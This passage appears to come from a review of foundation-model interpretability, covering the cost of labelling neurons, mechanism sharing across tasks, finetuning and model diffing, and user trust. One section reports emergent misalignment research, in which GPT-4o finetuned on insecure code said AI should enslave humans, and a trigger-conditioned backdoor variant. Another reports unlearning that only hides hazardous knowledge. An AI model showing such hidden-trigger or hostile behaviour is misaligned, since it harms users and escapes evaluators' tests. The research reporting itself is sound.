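The pattern is less regular in other models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 29% at 3 billion parameters to 39% at 7 billion, then fell. *Sparsing Law* (2024) also found that among models with similar proportions, the share of active neurons eventually reaches a level that depends only weakly on size. But if the share stays constant, the number of neurons needed grows as fast as the total. That number would stay constant only if the share fell as fast as the model grew, and neither group found that over the full range of any family.

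### Cleaner parts in a larger whole

More specialised neurons, like those in Cammarata's larger versions of InceptionV1, can be easier to label individually, but there are more of them.

Suppose 10% of the neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model are unclear, but only 4% in the largest. The smallest has about 37,000 neurons, so roughly 3,700 would be unclear. The largest has about 1.3 million, so about 53,000 would be unclear. A randomly chosen neuron would more likely be clear in the larger model, but an auditor who had to check every neuron would have 14 times as many unclear ones to investigate.

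The number of possible combinations of neurons grows faster than the number of neurons. There are about 98 million possible pairs among 14,000 neurons and about 41 billion among 286,000. Most pairs probably have no important interaction, but researchers have to find the ones that do.

Some questions require looking at only a fraction of these neurons. For example, a circuit of about a hundred can be enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Broader questions, such as whether anything in the model could produce a harmful answer, require looking at many more, because a neuron that is irrelevant to one prompt may matter for another.

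### Labelling millions of neurons

K2-Horizon has 20 million neurons, too many for people to label by hand. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with paid participants would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing every neuron in K2-Horizon would cost more than $70 million.

Automated labels can be far cheaper. If a language model used 10,000 tokens to label each neuron, at $1 per million tokens, each label would cost a cent and labeling all of K2-Horizon's neurons would cost $200,000. The token count and price are made up but plausible for a simple method. Agents that run experiments on each neuron, like those Tigges and colleagues used, would cost more.

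Some automated labelling already happens on a large scale. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse the insides of language models, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Small models may be good enough for some of the labelling. In one test by Chiaburu and colleagues, a labelling model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.328 and one with 26 billion scored 0.327.

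However, a correlation of 0.33 means that the labels account for only about 11% of the variation in activations. The captions may have left out details that the labelling model needed, so some of the missing accuracy may come from the method rather than the network. Two reasonable-sounding labels for the same feature can also disagree. Neuronpedia lists two machine-written labels for one feature of Gemma-2-27B. One is "clean room, clean up, clean slate", while the other describes the feature as responding to the letters "clean", including in names from computer code such as "nested_clean". Only the second would lead someone to expect the feature to be active in a program.

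Labels that are easy to produce let researchers search a large model for neurons that might matter, but the work of testing those labels grows with the size of the model. Software can do some of this testing, but people then have to check the software.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Some researchers doubt that any number of labels could add up to a full explanation. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a language model's most useful abilities are exactly those that no set of readable rules can capture. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

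1. Suppose we could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program from the 1980s that follows if-then rules written with the help of human experts.
4. But expert systems are much less capable than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

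The third step is the weak one, because the expert systems of the 1980s contained only rules that people had written down from interviews with experts. Their failure shows that interviewing experts was a poor way to find rules, not that every possible set of rules is equally weak. Researchers who take apart a trained network might find rules that no expert could have stated, as they already have in small networks that do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock.

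Cheng replies that no number of discrete rules can describe a skill such as butchery, because the best angle for the knife depends on the force, the force depends on the gap between the bones, and all of these change continuously. But language models run on digital computers, which carry out a finite list of exact steps, so a model's program and parameters together are a complete set of discrete rules for what it does. These rules are far too long for a person to understand, so the obstacle is their length and organisation.

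The proof also doesn't show that all of a model's valuable abilities resist explanation. Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a model does, it would follow only that some abilities do. Colin and colleagues tested features that were among the most important for classifying images, a valuable ability, and people located them much better than chance in all six models.

Cheng's paper cites a more modest result, that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This is easier to accept, and it still allows simple explanations of particular behaviours. Cheng supports research into these partial explanations but thinks safety should depend mainly on limiting what a model can do.

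### Size or breadth of data

Another view is that broad data, more than size, makes foundation models hard to interpret. The results for the six vision transformers fit this view fairly well. ViT-B is larger than ViT-S, yet its click score was almost six points higher. Among the five models of the same size, the foundation models scored between 6 and 15 points below ViT-B. Cammarata's versions of InceptionV1, all trained on the same data, also stayed readable at every size.

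However, ViT-B was also trained on a different task, sorting images into categories that people had chosen and named, which directly favoured features that people recognise. A model trained with the same labels on a much broader set of images might be just as easy to interpret. The comparison between models trained on one million and 400 million images doesn't settle this, because the training task changed along with the data and the test allowed answers by elimination.

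Breadth also affects how much testing an explanation needs, because a model that people use for almost anything needs explanations that hold up across a very wide range of inputs, even if the model is small. Besides the unfamiliar texts already mentioned, testingthewaters suggests testing explanations on system prompts and other documents that developers emphasised during training, since a model may treat these differently from ordinary text. The post offers no measurements, and it is about test texts rather than training texts.

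To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the breadth of the training data while keeping the model's size and training task the same. None of the experiments described here did that.

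## Is a foundation model one mechanism or many?

The work needed to explain a broad model depends on how much its tasks share the same internal mechanisms. Bommasani and colleagues considered the extent of this sharing central to understanding foundation models. A model might apply a limited set of general mechanisms to everything it does, or it might be more like a large collection of experts in one network, each with its own job. They thought it unlikely, for example, that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French.

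Suppose a model performs 1,000 tasks and each one needs ten mechanisms. If the tasks share a pool of 200 mechanisms, researchers have only those to explain, and the next task will probably need few new ones. If every task has its own ten, researchers have 10,000 to explain and must study each new task from scratch.

Researchers can test how far a model's tasks share mechanisms. If they do, disabling a part that one task needs should damage others, training on one task should change behaviour on others, and an explanation found with one kind of prompt should hold for another. If the mechanisms are separate, changes made for one task should have little effect on the rest, but a careful study of how a model gives medical advice would reveal almost nothing about how it gives legal advice.

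### What tasks have in common

Some of the clearest evidence for shared mechanisms comes from Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and language-specific features determined the output word. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Haiku gave a synonym in each language. An explanation of how Haiku finds opposites in English therefore covers much of what it does in French and Chinese.

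Different tasks can also use the same parts of a model. GPT-2 Medium can complete "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with "Anna", and can read a list of coloured objects and give the colour of one of them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that the circuits for these two tasks share 78% of their attention heads. Both tasks involve copying the right word from earlier in the text, so it makes sense that they would share a method.

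However, two tasks can use the same parts of a model without sharing a method, because the model may need some parts for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated which 10% of the model's parts contributed most to the answer. A task's circuit included every part that was in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. They then switched off each circuit and measured the damage to its own task and to the other five. They ran the experiment once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and once with single neurons.

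| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses from switching off its own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers differ little between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but even two examples of the same task mostly use different neurons. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same layer without using the same neurons in it. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

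Addition was the only task with important heads and layers of its own. In a stricter version of the test, switching off the parts of the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This somewhat supports the guess about GPT-3 and arithmetic.

The measured overlap also depends heavily on how researchers decide which parts matter. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the circuits of heads and layers had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. One of those methods, used on two different tasks, gave circuits with an average index of 0.56. The choice of method apparently changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

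Circuits that overlap can't necessarily do each other's tasks. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied a transformer that edits strings of symbols. Its circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had an overlap index of 0.36 to 0.42, while most pairs of circuits scored between 0.20 and 0.30. But these three circuits did worse than the others on tasks other than their own.

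### Many small rules for adding

A model may use many mechanisms even for a single task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a narrow rule. One neuron mainly raises the probability of the answer 5, including the forms "05" and "005". Others respond to numbers in a certain range, to numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a fixed value, or to two equal numbers.

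Suppose a model uses such rules to add 93 and 65. One neuron raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, another raises every answer that ends in 8, and a third raises every answer that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both of the first two neurons, and of these only 158 gets one from the third. None of the rules is a method of addition, but together they pick out the right answer. The parallel paths that Haiku uses for 36 + 59 work in a similar way.

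A large set of narrow rules makes addition harder to describe than one general procedure would. But word problems and code could still rely on the same rules, in which case researchers would need to describe them only once. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The three formats shared a core of important neurons, and the overlap was greatest when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. For problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

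That success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers copied activations only at the last token and in later layers, starting at about the point where a probe could already read the answer, so they may simply have given the model the finished answer. The formats probably share the neurons that turn a result into an output, but the model may reach that result differently in each format. Naganna and colleagues themselves cite Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that the attention paths that bring the numbers together in plain sums fail on word problems and code. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language, but both versions ended in a yes or no, so the shared parts may only have been handling the answer.

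In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) searched all the MLP layers and found much less overlap. They gave 13 models additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. To find a model's circuit for one format, they compared prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =", and picked the 1% of neurons that did most to make the model favour its answer to the first over its answer to the second.

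| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeral circuit (Jaccard) | Neurons shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 | About 25% |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 | About 14% |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 | About 13% |

Two random selections of 1% would share only about 1% of their neurons, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most of each circuit is specific to its format. The two experiments also used different problems. Naganna and colleagues looked for shared neurons only on problems that the models got right, while the models in this experiment got most of the worded problems wrong.

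Mixture-of-experts models separate some of their computation by design. In K2-Horizon, two tokens can pass through largely different neurons. But the model selects experts separately for each token, so a single task can involve many experts, and an expert need not specialise in one task. The tokens also normally go through the same attention layers. inneratom-ai found that some of the apparent specialisation of neurons in such models comes from the sorting of tokens among experts.

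### Predicting answers to new problems

De Varda and colleagues also tested whether the circuit for numerals could predict how well a model would do on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit. For each problem written in words, they added up how much the circuit's neurons contributed to the model's answer and checked whether the total was higher for correct answers.

The correlation between using the numeral circuit and getting the problem right was positive and statistically significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and nine for Italian, with medians of about 0.3 to 0.4. When a model barely used the circuit, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

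The model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler signal than use of the circuit, and it predicted whether answers were right at least as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for 12% of the variation in whether English answers were right, and circuit use accounted for 11%. The figures were 20% and 5% in Spanish, and 11% and 6% in Italian. Circuit use still added some information that the uncertainty didn't contain.

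It also isn't clear why using the circuit predicts success. A model that can't read Italian number words properly would probably fail to use the numeral circuit and get the sum wrong, so low use might be a symptom of an earlier failure. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the relationship should hold, and that they know which neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute.

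Prediction is harder for more difficult mathematics. Štefánik and colleagues set up a competition with altered olympiad problems that can mislead models as strong as GPT-5.2. There too, the model's confidence predicted better than a probe.

Small changes to a prompt can also add to a circuit without replacing it. Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit behind the "Anna and Tom" task on variants of the original prompt and found that the model reused the circuit with extra connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reviews such results and advises that for a new experiment, "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed".

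### What further training changes

People mostly use foundation models that have been finetuned, or trained further, for example to follow instructions or work in a particular field. An explanation of the original model is much more useful if it still applies after finetuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) found one case where it did, in a study of how a Llama model tracks which object is in which box. Versions finetuned on mathematics were better at this task but used mostly the same circuit as the original.

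In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found something similar in models that researchers had deliberately given unusual behaviours, such as responding to a secret trigger or picking up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Finetuning had reused functions that the models' neurons had already acquired in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of the finetuned models with those of the originals. Finetuning starts from the original parameters, so the 500th neuron in layer 10 has an obvious counterpart in the new model.

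Old mechanisms can persist even after finetuning that is supposed to remove them. Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that had undergone "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. Someone who only asked these models questions could conclude that the knowledge was gone, even though much of the mechanism behind the original answers remained.

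Comparing a model with its finetuned version is called model diffing. In a simple form, researchers run both models on the same texts, record the activations at the same layer and token positions, and calculate the average difference:

d = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

Researchers can study what finetuning changed by running the original and finetuned models on the same text and subtracting the original's activations from the finetuned model's. Anything that finetuning left unchanged cancels out, so they have to interpret only the change, not the whole model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that after training on a narrow subject, this difference reveals the subject even when the text is unrelated to it. Adding the difference to a model's activations made the model write text that resembled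 the finetuning data.

This may work less well on commercial models. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting to narrow data, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. An average over ordinary texts can also miss a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, because the relevant neurons may stay inactive without it. Comparing parameters avoids this problem because they are the same whether or not the trigger is present.

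### How insecure code led to hostile answers

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on many unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how far the change spread.

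Two comparisons help to explain the misalignment. A model finetuned on secure code showed almost none, so finetuning on code was not enough to cause it. A model finetuned on code with the same flaws also showed almost none when users had requested the insecure code for a security class, so that the assistant wasn't deceiving anyone. The misaligned model seems to have learned something general about how the assistant treats people, as well as how to write bad code.

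This is hard to explain if coding and conversation use entirely separate mechanisms. Researchers at OpenAI looked for the shared part in two steps, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They first found the autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the original and finetuned models, then changed these features one at a time while the model wrote many answers, to see which ones affected misalignment. Wang and colleagues, who used this method first, found a "toxic persona" feature that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the finetuned model reduced them.

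Apparently the finetuning mostly strengthened something the model had learned in pretraining from text about unpleasant people. That also helps explain why finetuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour.

A shared mechanism doesn't have to be active all the time, however. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues used training examples that contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers when it saw the trigger and almost none when it didn't. So a model's behaviour can change broadly in a way that most tests would miss.

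### Between the two poles

Current models seem to fall somewhere between one mechanism and a collection of independent experts. The same concept or character trait can affect many tasks, and different tasks often depend on the same attention heads and layers. But the individual neurons that matter vary a lot, even between two ways of writing the same sum. An explanation of how a model does one task is a sensible first hypothesis about a related task, and testing it is often faster than starting again.

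The evidence conflicts on whether larger models share more of their parts across languages and tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. Merullo and colleagues found that the overlap between tasks was less obvious in larger GPT-2 models. The tasks about names and coloured objects shared five of their ten most important attention heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although heads that copy words still seemed to play a role in both. More training doesn't necessarily make a model's circuits more uniform across examples of a task. Li and Subramani found that the circuits for different examples in the small model OLMo-2-1B overlapped most within the first 32 billion tokens of training and less later.

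Most of these measurements come from models with at most a few billion parameters, on tasks with very short answers. One of today's largest models may combine hundreds of mechanisms to produce a long piece of work, and knowing that some of them are shared doesn't explain how the model selects among them.

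## Does opacity lead people to trust models too much or too little?

Most people who use a foundation model decide whether to act on its answers without ever seeing its neurons or circuits. In experiments, they accept many wrong answers and reject many right ones because they are bad at telling the two apart. Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an answer, but do much less to help them notice when it is wrong.

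### Trust that follows reliability

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes from human factors research. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still paste its answer into a report. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), people who trust a system more than it deserves tend to misuse it, and people who trust it too little tend not to use it when they should.

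*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a trustworthy model because it sounds friendly is right by luck, and would also trust an untrustworthy model that sounded the same. A user whose trust is warranted relies on the model more or less depending on how reliable it is on the case at hand.

A user can trust a model the right amount overall but still misjudge which answers to trust. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 90 of the 100 at random. On average, the user will accept nine wrong answers and reject nine right ones.

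### Skill that doesn't carry over

We often judge people from a small sample of their work. A person who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so we can infer a lot about their next answer from one good one. This works much less well for a language model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses "jagged" to describe reliability that varies sharply between similar tasks.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a better model can give worse results. For example, two models might both be perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, but conclude that the stronger one can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the stronger model equal numbers of all three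 kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong, while the weaker model gets all its arithmetic problems right.

To study how people generalise, the researchers asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then showed participants the model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds.

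They used these predictions to score eight language models on how well their performance would match people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who rely on a model when they are at least 50% confident in it, but lowest (0.379) for users who require 99% confidence, compared with 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. That difference is small, and the beliefs were predicted from single examples, so this is fairly weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. But it does show that making a model more capable doesn't necessarily make it easier to know when to use it.

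People also seem to assume that tasks humans find hard are hard for models, according to research by Dreyfuss and Raux reviewed in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found no clear difference in how much people would pay to use a tool after it failed on easy tasks rather than hard ones, though we might expect mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more. The difficulty of the failed tasks did affect how well people expected the tool to perform.

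Fluent writing makes it harder to judge when to trust a language model. A person usually needs some knowledge of medicine to write a convincing paragraph about it, so a person's fluency is some evidence of competence. A language model can write equally fluent paragraphs about subjects it gets right and subjects it gets wrong.

### What people can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants couldn't see. The table shows how well each set of probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC,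 where guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Questions | People's estimates | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.592 | 0.781 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured this by grouping the estimates by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. For GPT-3.5, the gap averaged about 29 percentage points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

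In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. People gave higher estimates when the explanation began with "I am sure" than when it began with "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates for longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Confident wording can be useful if it is accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people were noticeably better at estimating how likely the model was to be right. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps mainly when people can check it elsewhere.

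These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time. But the comparison suggests that some misplaced trust comes from how products present answers rather than from technical opacity. People can use a model's probabilities as a warning without understanding its mechanism.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations could help people catch errors by giving them more to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people. Each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model that was right half the time. The model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column is the average for right and wrong answers.

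| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The sources were real and generally accurate, so we can't infer from these results how invented or irrelevant citations would affect people.

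Some bad explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. Still, if a model learned to write more consistent explanations without becoming more accurate, its errors would probably be harder to notice.

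Explanations can also make people overconfident about what a model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Asking people which explanations they like doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors added to some examples. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split a problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain series of steps. With the formats they preferred, they reported more errors in correct reasoning and often trusted the answer without wanting to check it.

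### Explanations that help

Arguments against an answer may be more useful than another argument for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants, in five groups of 25, were high school graduates who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and could earn a bonus for judging correctly.

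| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they were given arguments on both sides. Giving them the full reasoning led to just as many correct judgments, but mainly because they accepted more right answers. It did not make them accept more wrong ones, although the paper's abstract suggests that it did.

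These differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments, which could easily be due to chance. The rise to 58.0% with one-sided arguments could easily be chance too, though the larger experiment by Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased agreement with wrong answers.

Participants were poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the actual reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they couldn't have described how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. Even a model's own written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer.

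Showing people information about a model's internal activity can also help. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people tried to predict a model's behaviour from its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Their predictions got worse after they saw only the model's outputs, but improved when they saw a display based on its activations, especially one that followed the whole conversation. Predicting behaviour in this way is a narrower task than judging whether an answer is true.

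Trusting a model less doesn't always lead people to rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in a model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. People said they trusted the model less when using the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

### When caution becomes the commoner mistake

In several of these experiments, about half of the answers were wrong. Today's models do much better on many tasks, which leaves fewer wrong answers to accept and more right ones to reject. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and people accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as they did when they saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning. They will accept 27 wrong answers and reject about 238 right ones. The accepted errors would still do more harm in total if each were more than about nine times as harmful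 as a needless rejection.

People don't always accept more of a model's answers as they learn that it is usually right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how people can also remain too cautious if they use a model only for tasks they already consider safe, because they may never discover that a newer version can do others.

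### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks we should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she distinguishes these models from explanations, which usually come from a separate method that approximates an opaque model. A perfect approximation could replace the original, but an imperfect one will be wrong about some cases, and we may not know which.

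Even an approximation that matches a model's outputs can misrepresent how the model produces them. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model of its scores that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Outsiders couldn't settle the question by reading COMPAS because its owner keeps it secret, a case of institutional opacity.

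COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and past crimes predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score. A defendant could check those rules, and the facts entered into them, by hand.

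Rudin argues that simple models are usually no less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In work on New York's power grid, changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed changed accuracy by at most 1%. Readable models let engineers spot errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

In the August 2026 AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin gives a statistical reason why simple models can be accurate. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no model can predict. When data are this noisy, many different models fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. The argument can extend beyond tabular data. The Duke thesis *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*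 describes a network that predicts breast cancer risk from differences between the two breasts in a mammogram and is nearly as accurate as the best models.

In another interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin says policymakers should require a compelling reason before anyone uses a black box for a high-stakes decision. She also says people working with one either trust it blindly or don't trust it at all. The experiments suggest people's reactions are less extreme, since they accepted some answers and rejected others, but not very selectively.

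### Where simple models run out

No known simple model can do what a large one does on open-ended language tasks. A three-rule model can't summarise a medical history or answer whatever a user asks. Rudin accepts this, telling AIhub that nobody yet knows how to build an interpretable large language model, or even what would count as one.

This is a strong reply for tasks that need language, but not for every decision a language model could make. A bank that asks a chatbot to approve loans based on income and payment history has probably given up a readable model for little benefit. In mixed cases, a language model could extract facts from documents, a person could check them, and a simple model could then make the decision. The person would still have to look for facts the language model missed.

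Another reply is that we can rely on things we don't understand if they have passed good tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. If an opaque model detects cancer more reliably than any interpretable one, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

The comparison works best when the task is narrow, the model doesn't change, and people find out afterwards whether it was right. A drug trial tests a fixed compound in patients with a particular condition. A general-purpose model may get new kinds of requests every day, respond differently when a request is paraphrased, and change with the next update. Even a good test justifies relying on the model only for cases like those tested, and it doesn't show whether the model has used a wrong figure in one person's file.

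Tests can also be misleading. Rudin told Gulan about a model that predicted whether embryos would implant. It seemed nearly perfect because the data included many easy cases. If 80 of 100 cases are obvious and a model guesses on the other 20, it will still get about 90% right.

Rudin also accepts black boxes when people can check the output, as when software outlines an organ on a scan and a doctor corrects the outline. But the people who most need a model's help are often the least able to check its output. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged the bare answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they didn't.

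Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions based on a modest number of noisy but meaningful facts, particularly if the person affected may want to challenge the result. Opaque models are easiest to justify when they clearly outperform readable ones and either tests or people can reliably catch their mistakes.

### Interpretability as reassurance

Research into opaque models could encourage misplaced trust. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues warned that companies could exaggerate small advances in interpretability to justify continuing to use models that nobody really understands. Even a true finding can mislead people who hear only part of it. Lindsey and colleagues said their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A customer who saw only the successful examples might think researchers could trace any answer the model gave.

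People are unlikely to notice on their own when they have misunderstood a model. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. In a comparison of six vision transformers, people were most confident about the features of one model, even though they were worst at locating that model's features.

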